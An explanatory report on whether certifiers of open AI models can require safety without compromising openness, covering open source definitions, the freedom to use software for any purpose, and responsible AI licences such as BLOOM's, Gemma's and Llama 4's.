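# Safety criteria in public-interest certification of open AI models

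## Open models, licences and certificates

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as an X-ray image, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish their models for anyone to download, run and change. Several organisations now define what a developer must publish before calling a model open, or certify models as serving the public interest. Their criteria deal mostly with licences and documents. People in the field disagree about whether these organisations can also require safety without giving up openness, and about how much harm a safety requirement would prevent.

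### What a developer releases

The core of a release is the model's weights, also called parameters. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its licence and whatever else the developer publishes.

Weights are of little use on their own. Deployment code loads and runs them, training code shows how the developer produced them, and training data are the texts, images or records from which the model learned. Documentation usually includes a model card, which describes intended uses, performance and known risks, and a data card, which describes what the dataset contains and how it was collected.

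*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a complete release into 17 parts and sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture (the layout of its network), the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, so that outsiders can check the developer's test scores. Class I adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and weights saved at earlier stages of training. Access to the data matters for safety because someone who finds, using only the weights, that a model treats two groups of patients differently can then look for the cause.

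Hardly any prominent developer goes that far. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) surveyed 68 models and found that 28 were closed. Half of the other 40 had an open source licence and half had a more restrictive one. None qualified as open source AI, meaning a system that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose, with the parts needed to do so. RedMonk used labels that the G7's digital ministers approved in May 2026. The ministers reserve "open weights" for models under an open source licence and call those under more restrictive licences "weights available", so their term is narrower than the usual sense of "open-weight".

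A licence is a rights holder's permission to use a work, subject to any conditions the holder sets. An open source licence lets people use, inspect, modify and redistribute the work without restricting what they do with it. Other licences contain use restrictions, which are clauses that forbid certain uses of a model, such as surveillance or medical advice. A responsible AI licence (RAIL) grants broad access but includes use restrictions, which users must pass on to anyone they give the model to. Many developers attach no licence. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had none.

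It is unclear how firmly a licence binds the users of weights. The standard open source licences were written for code, and White and colleagues argue that weights are data and need a different kind of licence. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* leaves open whether copyright covers weights at all. If it does not, a licensor has to enforce conditions through contract or some other right.

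Whatever the licence, a developer cannot recall released weights. Each download is a complete copy that runs on the user's own hardware without contacting the developer, and it can be shared with other people or uploaded to another website. Deleting the original page does not affect existing copies. A company that hosts its model can block an abusive customer, filter requests or quickly replace a faulty version, whereas a developer who has published weights can only offer a corrected version, which users may not install. White and colleagues list developers' inability to rescind access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of open models, and note that these properties bring both benefits and risks. A hospital, for instance, can run such a model without sending patient records to anyone.

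Makers of ordinary open software can easily lose track of who uses it, because adopters need no permission and often do not report back. In November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance published a map of where governments run 18 open software products. Its researchers had to rely on desk research and enquiries to find the 244 active deployments they recorded in 103 countries.

### Licences, definitions, certificates and laws

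A certification scheme consists of published criteria, a procedure for checking whether they are met, and a label or listing for what passes. People most often confuse it with three other instruments.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it does | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The holder of rights in the model | Permits use, on conditions | The holder can end the permission or sue |
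| Definition | A standards body or a community | Fixes the meaning of a term, such as "open source" | Others can dispute the use of the term |
| Certificate | A certifying body | Attests that one product met the criteria | The body can withdraw the label |
| Law | A legislature | Binds everyone within its scope, willing or not | Regulators and courts can impose penalties |

Certification is voluntary, so a developer who dislikes the criteria can publish the model without the label. Developers cannot opt out of a statute such as the European Union's AI Act in this way. Because a certifier holds no rights in the model, withdrawing a certificate removes only the label, and people can keep using every copy of the model.

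Three bodies matter most for open models, and only one of them runs a certification scheme in the full sense. The governments of Norway and Sierra Leone, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT started the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) in 2019, after a UN panel called for shared open technology. A digital public good (DPG) is an open digital product that the DPGA has found to meet the nine indicators of its DPG Standard, which include open licensing and "do no harm by design". Recognition lasts one year, after which the DPGA reassesses the product. The DPGA's *DPG Registry* has listed three open AI systems among its 243 entries, although the foreword to a UN University study of June 2026 put the number of formally recognised AI systems at zero. By either count, the scheme has so far certified mainly software, data and content.

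The DPG label can help a product attract funding and contracts. Governments and funders search the registry for products to adopt or support, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *About Digital Public Goods*. *Spurring new Digital Public Goods* (Flory, 2022) describes start-ups that had already earned the recognition when they left UNICEF's Venture Fund, after mentors helped them meet the standard. The UN University study *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends that funding and procurement decisions depend on regular outcome reports as well as the initial label. If buyers rely on the label alone, a weak safety criterion could do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have run their own tests.

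The Open Source Initiative (OSI), founded in 1998, maintains the accepted definition of open source software and a list of licences that meet it. In October 2024 it added a definition of open source AI. It reviews legal documents, not individual systems. When volunteers tested existing models against the new definition, Pythia and OLMo passed and Llama 2 and Mixtral failed, but the OSI stressed that these results were "not certifications of any kind". *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* (Open Source Initiative) gives its purposes as informing regulators and combating "openwashing", the practice of calling restricted models open source. Governments draw on the definition, and the Open Source Initiative (2026) reports that OSI staff helped to draft the G7 ministers' labels. On safety, the OSI holds that responsible development and use are "a separate conversation".

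The Model Openness Framework, which has 17 parts and three classes, comes from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects. A developer enters the parts and licences of a release into a web form, receives a class and displays the matching badge, mainly for reputation. No central authority assigns the classes. Other people can file a dispute, but developers who misstate the facts risk only damage to their reputation. The framework therefore has the criteria and label of a certification scheme, but applicants assess their own releases. White and colleagues also put AI safety, security, privacy and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) outside its scope. Of the three, only the DPGA has a criterion about harm.

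### Three kinds of harm

"Harm" covers at least three different things here, and a rule that works against one can be useless against another.

Public debate focuses mostly on deliberate misuse, in which a model works as its user intends, for example to write malware, mass-produce disinformation or generate illegal images. Models can also fail in ordinary use, without any ill will. A diagnostic model may misread scans from patients who differ from those in its training data, a chatbot may invent a dosage, or a model may repeat a private address that it memorised in training. The third kind of harm is already present in the training data, as when a developer collects medical records without consent or a collection of web images includes photographs of child abuse. The people concerned were wronged before anyone ran the model, and publishing the dataset can spread the harm further.

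A certifier has most control over the data, because it can demand to inspect a dataset before listing the model. Ordinary failures are harder to control. Tests can reveal some, but a model that works well in one country's clinics may fail in another's. Stinckwich and colleagues observe that AI systems cause harm largely when somebody deploys them, rather than when the developer releases them. But the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* covers only the design of the core product, not local installations.

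Misuse is the hardest problem for a certifier because the person who misuses a model never applies for a certificate. A working group that the DPGA convened with UNICEF noted that open-source developers often cannot see what later users do and may not consider themselves liable for it. Misuse should be assessed by marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. For example, a small model that writes clumsy phishing emails adds little risk when people can already download better models.

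### When a safety criterion is meaningful

A safety criterion is a certification requirement meant to reduce harm from a model through its data, testing, behaviour or maintenance. In this report, a criterion is meaningful only if it passes all four tests below. These tests are the report's own, not any certifier's rules.

1. Some candidates fail it. "The developer has considered the risks of the model" excludes nobody, because any applicant can write that sentence.
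2. People other than the developer can check it. "The training data contain no personal information" fails this test if the developer keeps the data closed.
3. It addresses a real harm. Suppose that a model must refuse to tell users which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Testers could check this, and some models would fail, but the same warning is on the bottles, so the marginal risk is close to nil.
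4. It still counts after someone modifies the model. A rule that the model must refuse to write malware can pass the other tests and fail here, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away and share the result.

The first test is whether some models would fail the criterion as they stand. A developer who wants the label may repair a model before applying, so the certifier's records may show no failures even though the criterion prompted the repair.

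The result of the fourth test depends on the kind of harm. Refusals do little to stop a determined misuser who can remove them, but they may still protect the many people who run the model as published, for example if a health chatbot declines to guess at a dosage. A certifier could therefore reasonably require refusals as a guard against ordinary failure, but would mislead the public by presenting them as a barrier to misuse. Criteria about training data tend to last longer. If a developer removes private records before training, no later user can extract them from the weights, even after modifying the model.

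A criterion can pass the four tests and still do more harm than good if only large companies can afford to meet it. Suppose an outside audit costs more than a university group spent on training a model to recognise crop diseases. The group would probably skip certification and publish the model anyway, so the audit requirement would protect nobody. The DPGA's working group proposed mandatory documentation and an estimate of the carbon footprint of training, but conceded that both might burden small teams. Stinckwich and colleagues criticise it for not also proposing lighter requirements for small developers or help in meeting the full ones.

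### Compatibility and meaningfulness

Whether a safety criterion is compatible with openness and whether it is meaningful are separate questions. A criterion is compatible with openness if a model can satisfy it while anyone remains free to use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. The four tests determine whether it is meaningful.

A criterion that requires every developer to publish a statement supporting responsible use is compatible with openness, because it takes no freedom from anyone. But it is meaningless, because every applicant can easily comply. A criterion that requires developers to give the weights only to vetted hospitals, under contract, is meaningful but incompatible with openness. Some developers would fail it, and an outsider could check compliance by trying to download the weights. It would reduce misuse, and even modified copies would stay with known holders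 who had signed an agreement.

Whether a safety criterion is compatible with openness sometimes depends on which definition of openness applies. For example, a rule that no release may include identifiable patient records is compatible with the OSI's definition. The OSI wants open source AI to exist in medicine, so it lets developers describe training data that cannot lawfully be shared instead of publishing them. The DPGA requires open training data. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) defend that requirement on behalf of the DPGA's secretariat and accept that it excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data. A model trained on patient records can therefore follow the privacy rule and still qualify as open source AI, but not as a digital public good.

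## The freedom to use a model for any purpose

The OSI and the DPGA disagree about training data, but both build on an older rule that an open licence must not limit the purposes for which people use a work. The rule comes from software, and its defenders developed most of their arguments long before anyone applied them to AI models. It clearly excludes licences that forbid harmful uses, so the DPGA rejects responsible AI licences. It is less clear whether the rule also excludes other kinds of safety requirement.

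### From free software to open source AI

The Free Software Foundation, a US non-profit that Richard Stallman founded in 1985, defines free software by four freedoms: to run a program, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute modified versions. The freedom to run the program "as you wish, for any purpose" is number 0 because the foundation considered it more basic than the others but added it after they had been numbered 1 to 3. Under the definition, published in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, any person or organisation may run a free program for any kind of job without having to contact the developer.

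This freedom means that a developer must not forbid or stop anyone from running the program. It does not entitle users to any particular feature. If the code "arbitrarily rejects certain meaningful inputs", the program may be useless and still count as free, because users can remove that code and publish the result.

The Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) test for software licences, contains the same rule in two clauses. Clause 5 bars discrimination against any person or group, and clause 6 bars restrictions on using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The OSI's reasons are mostly practical. According to *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (OSI, 2006), clause 5 is meant to attract the widest range of contributors, and clause 6 is meant mainly to stop licensors from excluding commercial users.

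Bruce Perens, who wrote the definition, also had ethical restrictions in mind. His *Analysis of the Open Source Definition* (1999) describes an electronic design program from the University of California, Berkeley, whose licence barred the South African police from using it. He thought the sentiment was laudable under apartheid, but after apartheid ended, people who had built on the program still had to attach the ban to their own versions. Perens added that open source software must be equally usable by an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion organisation.

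In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative applied the rule to AI. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and to study, modify and share it. So that people can modify the system, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer who releases only a model, or only weights, must meet the same requirements to call them open source.

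*The Open Source AI Definition* deliberately leaves out safety. In version 0.0.2, an early draft, the drafters conceded that an open source system would not necessarily be safe, but thought that openness "won't be an impediment either". Version 0.0.5 had a section headed "Out of scope issues", in which the Open Source Initiative explained that the definition neither tells developers how to build an ethical, trustworthy or responsible system nor prevents them from building one. The final text has no such section. The Open Source Initiative does claim an indirect benefit, because published information helps outsiders audit systems and speeds up safety research.

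### Critics of the AI definition

Some critics find the definition too lenient about training data. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that supports free software projects, objects that the public cannot reproduce a system without adequate access to its training data. He attributes the leniency to the OSI's refusal to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, and would have preferred it to issue recommendations for the time being. Amanda Brock, head of the British organisation OpenUK, told FOSS Force in 2025 that existing definitions should cover software and data, and that perhaps a new one for models could fill the gap between them. In the same article, Perens observed that openwashing had continued regardless.

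This dispute also affects safety because outsiders cannot check closed data for private records. The Open Source Initiative makes an exception for data that nobody may share, but it requires developers to share whatever else they lawfully can and to state where others can find or buy data available elsewhere.

Others find the definition too strict about use. In Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller call the definition "conservative" because it excludes responsible AI licences, which cover a substantial proportion of the available models. A legal commentary, Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, describes the approach as "take it or leave it" and suggests that several tiers of openness might work better. Volunteers who tried out the definition judged that the language models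 BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the legal terms.

### What the Model Openness Framework leaves out

The three classes in the Linux Foundation's framework measure how much a developer publishes, with Class I the most complete. None of the classes allows restrictions on how the model is used. White and colleagues therefore count GPT-J, which has a standard open source licence, as open, and BLOOM, which has a responsible AI licence, as "source-available".

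A higher class does not mean a safer model. Developers must publish evaluation results in every class, but they choose what to evaluate. The options include tests for bias, toxicity, efficiency and accuracy, and there is no minimum score. The model card must have an open licence, but the framework only recommends that it cover risks and mitigations. A model could therefore reach Class I without being tested for harmful behaviour, or after failing every such test. White and colleagues acknowledge that bias, safety and other harms "remain a concern", and reply that open models and data allow outsiders to audit them. That is true, but the framework does not require anyone to do so.

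### The case against use restrictions

The principle has long had opponents. Members of the ethical-source movement write public licences with what Mitchell (2020), in *This Mess We're In*, calls "ethically motivated restrictions on use". Open Future, a think tank that works on open sharing, has asked whether the definition of openness should include such licences. The case against these licences rests on four premises, and opponents of the principle have an answer to each.

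The most basic premise is that people should not need permission to use open work. Meshed Insights' *No To "No Hacking" Clauses* (2017) attributes "the whole open source phenomenon" to permission given in advance, which lets developers build on a component without seeking anyone's approval. But most users of a restricted model do not need to ask for permission either. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes responsible AI licences, concedes that they are not open source but still calls them "open", since anyone may reuse, adapt and sell the model outside the forbidden uses. Tarkowski and Keller likewise think that such models can offer a meaningful form of openness. A ban on surveillance, for example, does not restrict a teacher who uses a model to draft exercises. The premise therefore matters mainly when users cannot tell whether a ban applies to them.

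Defenders of the principle say that this happens often, because the clauses are vague. Meshed Insights gives the example of a ban on "hacking", a word that programmers use for ingenious repairs as well as for break-ins. An employee who met such a clause would have to ask a manager, who would probably ask a lawyer, and the delay would put people off even if the answer was yes. Ethical-source licensors can respond that this is a drafting problem, which they can address by naming specific uses or borrowing terms from human rights law, and that businesses sign contracts full of words like "reasonable" every day. Better drafting does help, but a public licence binds thousands of strangers, who can't ask what a clause means as easily as the parties to a contract can. Even a fairly precise ban on surveillance leaves a hospital unsure whether it may use a model to watch for patients who fall out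 of bed.

The third premise is that restrictions accumulate. Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, imagines programs that users may not apply to meat processing, or to pigs, or to spinach. An operating system combines hundreds of components, so its users would have to check hundreds of licences before each task, and he expects that most would switch to proprietary systems. Standardisation could address this, since a hundred licences that forbid the same few uses are no harder to follow than one. But Tarkowski, in *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, describes the responsible AI licences as an open-ended family and counts the proliferation of licences among the unresolved issues. Stallman's argument is also weaker for AI than for operating systems, because a user often depends on one model rather than hundreds of linked programs. It applies somewhat more when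 developers combine several models or build a new one on top of another.

Finally, use restrictions raise the question of who should decide which uses are wrong. Stallman compares a use restriction to a pen sold with conditions about what the buyer may write. People disagree about animal experiments and military work, and he does not want a software developer to settle such matters for everyone else. Larry Rosen, a lawyer who was drafting an explanation of the definition in 2003, wrote in *OSD#5 needs a patch?* that proponents of open source do not want software to be a "battleground" for political or philosophical wars. He gave this as a reason for the rule against discrimination.

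Ethical-source advocates reply that a developer who permits every use has also made a moral choice. Tarkowski points to openly licensed photographs that ended up in datasets for training face recognition, which he regards as an unethical use and a side effect of open sharing. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the designers of BLOOM's licence accept that there can be friction between openness and responsible use, but maintain that the two "are not mutually exclusive". Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), who helped develop the responsible AI licences, sees them as a social institution that could set norms for a community.

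Stallman's point about moral disagreement is persuasive for meat but much less so for torture, which hardly anyone defends openly. On torture, he argues instead that a ban would not work, because a government that tortures people will ignore the licence. Evidence could overturn that claim about enforcement. The Free Software Foundation, however, objects on principle. *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) summarises an April 2026 letter in which the foundation called responsible AI licences nonfree and unethical because they deny users their freedom.

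All four premises concern private prohibitions that stay attached to the work when it is shared. They give no reason to object when a developer tests a model before release or a certifier declines to endorse it.

### Four hard cases

Douglas Crockford, who popularised JSON, a common text format for exchanging data between programs, released his software for it under a standard open source licence with one extra sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The Free Software Foundation classes the licence as nonfree, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used open source projects, barred its projects from including code under it. Crockford has told audiences that lawyers wrote to ask for an exemption, and that he once gave IBM, "its customers, partners, and minions" permission to use one of his tools for evil. This confirms the worry about vague clauses,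 since careful companies went back to the rights holder over a sentence that probably never prevented any evil use.

The Hippocratic License is a more serious attempt. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a programmer and the founder of the ethical-source movement, published it in September 2019, when some developers were protesting against US immigration authorities' use of open source tools. It forbids uses that harm people, and later versions tie the ban to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This makes the standard less personal than "Good, not Evil" and gives a court something to interpret. It still fails clause 6 because it forbids certain uses, however well it defines them. The OSI asked Ehmke to remove wording that suggested the licence was open source. Around the same time, the free software developer Matthew Garrett wrote on his blog mjg59 (2019) that new kinds of restrictive licence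 were incompatible with existing ideas of free software but raised "genuine issues" that the community should consider.

A licence clause that says only "do not break the law" can do harm, even though it seems to forbid nothing that is still allowed. Perens considered such clauses pointless because criminal law applies whether or not a licence mentions it. The OSI lets a licence remind users of export controls but does not let it make compliance a condition. The Free Software Foundation draws the same line, arguing that a licence should not extend a government's export rules to people outside its jurisdiction. Laws also change. If a government banned criticism of the army, a journalist who had used a program to write a critical article could lose the right to use it. The clause would give the developer a private power to enforce the censorship law, which few developers want.

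Both organisations accept copyleft, although it imposes a real condition. A copyleft licence requires people who distribute a program, modified or not, to pass on the freedoms they received. The Open Source AI Definition explicitly allows such terms for AI systems. Copyleft differs from a use restriction because it applies regardless of the user's purpose. A hospital and a spammer have the same duties when they pass the program on, and neither has any duty while running it privately. The boundary between copyleft and use restrictions is not perfectly sharp. Mitchell (2018), in *OSD Copyleft Regulation*, argues that meaningful limits on copyleft will have to come from outside the Open Source Definition.

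Copyleft shows how far a safety condition in a licence could go. A licence could require everyone who publishes a modified model to rename it and mark the changes as their own. The Free Software Foundation accepts both requirements, unless they are so burdensome that they effectively prevent publication. But it would not accept a licence that allowed people to publish only modifications that pass a safety test, because it does not regard a program as free if users may make only changes that somebody else considers an improvement.

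### Five places to attach a safety requirement

A use restriction is only one form of safety requirement. Safety requirements can be attached in at least five places, and the principle applies differently to each.

| Place | Example | Compatible with the principle? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's permission | Nobody may use the model for surveillance | No |
| The producer's conduct before release | The developer removes identifiable patient records before training | Yes |
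| The released model | The published version declines to guess at a drug dosage | Yes, if users may change this behaviour |
| The right to the label | Only versions that the certifier has examined may display its mark | Yes, if people may use and share unlabelled versions |
| Maintenance afterwards | The developer answers reports of faults and publishes corrections | Yes, if users may decline the corrections |

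Duties that a producer must meet before release do not reduce users' freedom. The Open Source AI Definition already requires developers to explain how they obtained, selected and filtered their data. In its published answers, the OSI also accepts that other bodies may demand more than the definition does, and names the Digital Public Goods Standard as an example. A certifier only has to avoid asking developers to conceal anything the definition requires them to disclose. For example, it can ask a developer to exclude nerve-agent recipes from the training data, but not to train on them and conceal that they were included.

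Requirements on the released model are compatible with freedom 0 because that freedom does not guarantee any function. Stallman writes that developers determine what their software can be used for when they decide what functionality to implement, and that they have no duty to build features that lend themselves to activities they dislike. A model that refuses some requests is therefore as free as a program that rejects some inputs. But the Free Software Foundation tolerates such a program only because users can change it, and the same freedom weakens the model's protection by letting a determined misuser train the refusals away.

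A certifier would go too far if it required a model that nobody could modify. The Free Software Foundation does not consider software free if the device it comes on runs other people's modified versions but blocks the user's own. The case is less clear for weights that a developer has deliberately made hard to retrain. The licence would permit changes that the developer had tried to prevent, and the Open Source Initiative might object, since its Open Source Definition bans deliberately obfuscated source code.

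Control over labels has a long history in open source. Clause 4 of the Open Source Definition lets a licence require modified versions to carry a different name or version number. Perens gave the example of Netscape, which could keep the name Navigator for its own browser and make everyone else use another, such as Mozilla. The Free Software Foundation also allows a licence to require the removal of a logo. A certifier can therefore require its mark to be removed from a retrained model, but only if it legally controls the mark. Kühn notes that the OSI failed to pursue a trademark for "open source" early on and so cannot stop Meta from applying the term to its Llama models.

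Maintenance duties are compatible with freedom 0 as long as they bind the developer and not the users. A certifier may require a contact address, a deadline for answering reports and a public notice when a serious fault is discovered. It may not require users to register, report what they do or install each update, because freedom 0 includes the freedom not to deal with the developer. The developer also may not keep the power to recall the model from users who have done nothing wrong, because the Free Software Foundation insists that the freedoms be permanent and irrevocable for them.

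A requirement worded as a rule about the producer's conduct can restrict the user's permission. For example, if a certifier told developers to check the identity and plans of everyone who asks for the weights, users would have to ask for permission and some would not get it. That requirement belongs in the first row of the table. Of the five places a requirement can fall, only the user's permission conflicts with the principle by its nature.

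### When public buyers require the label

This conclusion depends on people being able to ignore a label, which a government could make difficult. Suppose a health ministry runs nearly all of a country's hospitals and buys only certified models. A developer without the label would have almost no hospital customers there, and doctors could not choose its model at work, so a licence that allows any use would not help them much.

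Stinckwich and colleagues would tie procurement to outcome reports as well as the label. They also recommend that the standard for AI systems include an annex on public value and risk, with a few mandatory indicators. They would assess openness with the Model Openness Framework, which has no safety threshold, so the safety assessment would depend mostly on the rest of the standard, including the new annex.

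The objection does not show that a safety label makes a model less open. The ministry has limited only its own choices, as buyers do when they insist on warranties or accessible design. Private clinics, researchers and the doctors when at home can still run the uncertified model, and the developer cannot stop them. If parliament extended the requirement to everyone, that would be a law, and free software licences have never exempted users from the law. The developer could still release the model without writing that law into the licence.

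The objection is more convincing for modified models. If a rural hospital retrains a certified model on notes in the local language, the new model may serve its patients better, but it no longer carries the label, so the ministry's rules forbid the hospital to use it. This resembles the locked devices on which, in the Free Software Foundation's words, the freedom to change a program becomes "an empty pretense". Public hospitals would get little benefit from the still-open licence.

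This problem is more serious if certification costs a lot and buyers accept no other evidence. A ministry could let the hospital repeat only the tests that its changes might affect, or accept equivalent results without the label. It could also exempt small trials. If the ministry demanded a full new certificate for every local change, most hospitals would probably keep the original model, including any faults they knew how to fix.

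## How responsible AI licences work

BigScience, an open research collaboration, wrote an influential early responsible AI licence (RAIL) in 2022 for its multilingual language model BLOOM. BigScience then turned it, almost unchanged, into OpenRAIL-M, a general licence that other developers could apply to their own models.

### The BLOOM licence, clause by clause

The licence from BigScience (2022) opens much like Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence. Everyone gets a free, worldwide and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, modify and share the model, plus a patent licence that also covers selling it. Both grants are subject to the rest of the licence, including its restrictions, which apply to the weights and anything derived from them but not to the accompanying code.

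An attachment to the BLOOM licence lists 13 forbidden uses. Some are defined by the user's intentions, such as spreading verifiably false information "with the purpose of harming others". Others are forbidden whatever the user's intentions, including giving medical advice, interpreting medical results, and generating information for use in law enforcement, asylum procedures or the courts. The licence's designers write in the OECD catalogue that BigScience ruled out some uses for ethical or legal reasons and others because of the model's technical limitations. They drew on the project's ethical charter and on the EU's AI Act, then a draft.

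The clauses about intent target deliberate misuse, while the ban on medical advice mainly guards against ordinary mistakes by the model. That ban also affects people with good intentions. A clinic could not use BLOOM to explain test results to patients in a local language, even if a doctor checked every answer. The licence from BigCode, a later research project on models that write code, narrowed the ban. It forbids medical advice only if the advice is meant to replace a professional's, and in law enforcement and asylum cases it forbids only fully automated decisions.

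Another BLOOM clause forbids generating text "in any context" without disclosing that a machine wrote it. A researcher responding to yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License* objected that the clause affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. BigCode's version of the clause applies only when someone places the content in public. In *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a guide to an interim version of its licence, BigCode concedes that its restrictions do not cover every harmful use and can be too generic or too narrow.

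BigScience claims no rights in BLOOM's outputs, but users are accountable for them and may not use them in ways the licence forbids. The restrictions also apply to any other model trained on BLOOM's outputs to perform similarly.

The clause on updates reserves BigScience's right to update the model and to block misuse remotely, and it obliges users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The power to block is mostly theoretical for downloaded weights. According to BigCode's guide, its models have no built-in mechanism for restricting them, although a company that hosts a model can revoke a customer's access key. BigCode dropped the duty to update, which could spread corrections but would hinder researchers who need to repeat an experiment on an old version.

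BLOOM's licence has no clause that ends it if someone misuses the model. Its only termination clause ends the patent licence of users who sue over patents in the model. BigScience could argue that its permission never covered forbidden uses, but the word "irrevocable" may weaken that argument. BigCode's licence is firmer. It omits "irrevocable", makes compliance with the restrictions a condition of the grant, and states that it is a contract as well as a copyright and patent licence. The contract could matter if courts decide that copyright does not protect weights.

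### From the original model to the end user

Suppose a university fine-tunes BLOOM (trains it further on a smaller dataset) to answer questions about farming. A start-up then builds the new model into a chat app for farmers.

The university may publish its version under its own terms, but these must include BigScience's use restrictions as an enforceable provision. It must also tell recipients about the restrictions, give them a copy of the licence, mark the files it changed and keep the existing copyright notices.

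The start-up may never have contact with BigScience, because it gets both the model and the restrictions from the university. It doesn't give anyone the weights, but hosting a model counts as distribution under the BLOOM licence, so the app's terms of use must also contain the restrictions. According to BigCode's guide, the same is true for a company that fine-tunes a model to power a coding assistant. The assistant counts as a derivative, so the customers' terms must include the restrictions.

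A farmer can ask the app when to irrigate, but the start-up is not allowed to let it advise him on a rash from a pesticide. If he prints its irrigation advice in a leaflet for his neighbours, the leaflet must state that a machine wrote the text. A rival that trains its own model to imitate the app's answers has also made a derivative of BLOOM, even if the rival never handled BLOOM's weights.

The duty to pass on the restrictions helps with the hardest of the four tests for a meaningful criterion, which is whether it still has effect after someone modifies the model. Although a user can train away a model's refusals, the restrictions still legally apply to the retrained model. In practice, this depends on everyone in the chain passing them on. If the start-up leaves the restrictions out of its terms, the farmers will probably never hear of them. The duty also does not ensure that anyone acts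 on a breach.

BigCode's licence is more flexible, since people who share a model may replace the restrictions with similar ones that serve the same purpose. It also requires them to keep the model's documentation and to document any modifications at least as well. This requirement applies whatever the model is used for, so it resembles copyleft more than a use restriction. A certifier could ask for the same documentation without endorsing the list of forbidden uses.

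### Safety and commercial clauses in company licences

Large companies have written their own licences with use restrictions, and some of these licences also include clauses that protect the company's business. As a rough distinction, safety clauses depend on what someone does with the model, whereas commercial clauses usually depend on who the user is, how much they earn or how they brand a product.

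Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, the licence for its earlier open-weight Gemma models, consists mostly of safety clauses. It closely resembles the BLOOM licence in requiring users to pass on the restrictions and in its treatment of outputs. But Google may terminate the agreement for any breach, after which the user must delete every copy of the model and its derivatives. The forbidden uses are listed in a separate document, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which Google reserves the right to update. The rules may therefore change after a developer has built a product on one of these models, whereas BLOOM's list is part of the licence itself.

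Meta's licence for its Llama models mixes the two kinds. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) incorporates a use policy and lets Meta terminate the agreement for a breach. It also requires a separate licence, which Meta may refuse, for any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out. A company that passed the threshold later would not need one. Distributors must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to improve another model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Llama 2 had been stricter. Fortune (2023) reported that its terms barred people from using it to improve rival language models.

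Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the safety rules, which forbid, among other things, malware, fraud, military uses, the unlicensed practice of medicine and the operation of critical infrastructure. Users also may not remove safety measures, which on its face covers a researcher who removes a model's refusals to test how easily that can be done. The policy withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union, whatever their intended use. They may still use other people's products that contain the models. Meta does not give a reason for this restriction in the policy.

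| | BLOOM RAIL (2022) | Earlier Gemma terms | Llama 4 licence (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | 13, listed in the licence | Separate policy, which Google may update | Separate policy |
| Duty when sharing the model | Write the restrictions into the new terms | Write the restrictions into the new terms | Include a copy of the licence |
| Termination for misuse | No express clause | Yes, with deletion of all copies | Yes, with deletion of all copies |
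| Limit on large companies | None | None | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users |

A certifier that accepted "a responsible licence" as evidence of safety would have to distinguish between these clauses. The 700 million threshold does nothing for safety, because it excludes a very large company with harmless plans but admits a small group of fraudsters.

### The case for use restrictions

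Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) made the fullest early argument for these licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. They worried that developers had few options between releasing a model without conditions and withholding it, as OpenAI initially did with the full version of its language model GPT-2. Ethical guidelines cannot be enforced directly, and legislation takes years. A licence is available immediately and lets the people who know a model's weaknesses decide which uses to prohibit.

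Contractor and colleagues show how to turn such knowledge into licence clauses. One example is a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States. It forecasts badly elsewhere, so the licence would forbid using it outside that region. Another is an image-captioning program that always makes a guess, even about objects that were not in its training data. The licence would forbid using it to identify things for visually impaired people, because a wrong caption might harm them.

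These clauses address a real danger and are much more precise than a ban on "evil". But a weakness can be temporary, and the sample licence that Contractor and colleagues drafted also applies its restrictions to derivative works. If it contained the captioning clause, a charity that retrained the program until it was reliable would still need the original developer's permission to offer it to blind people. A warning in the model card would give users the same information without requiring the charity to get permission.

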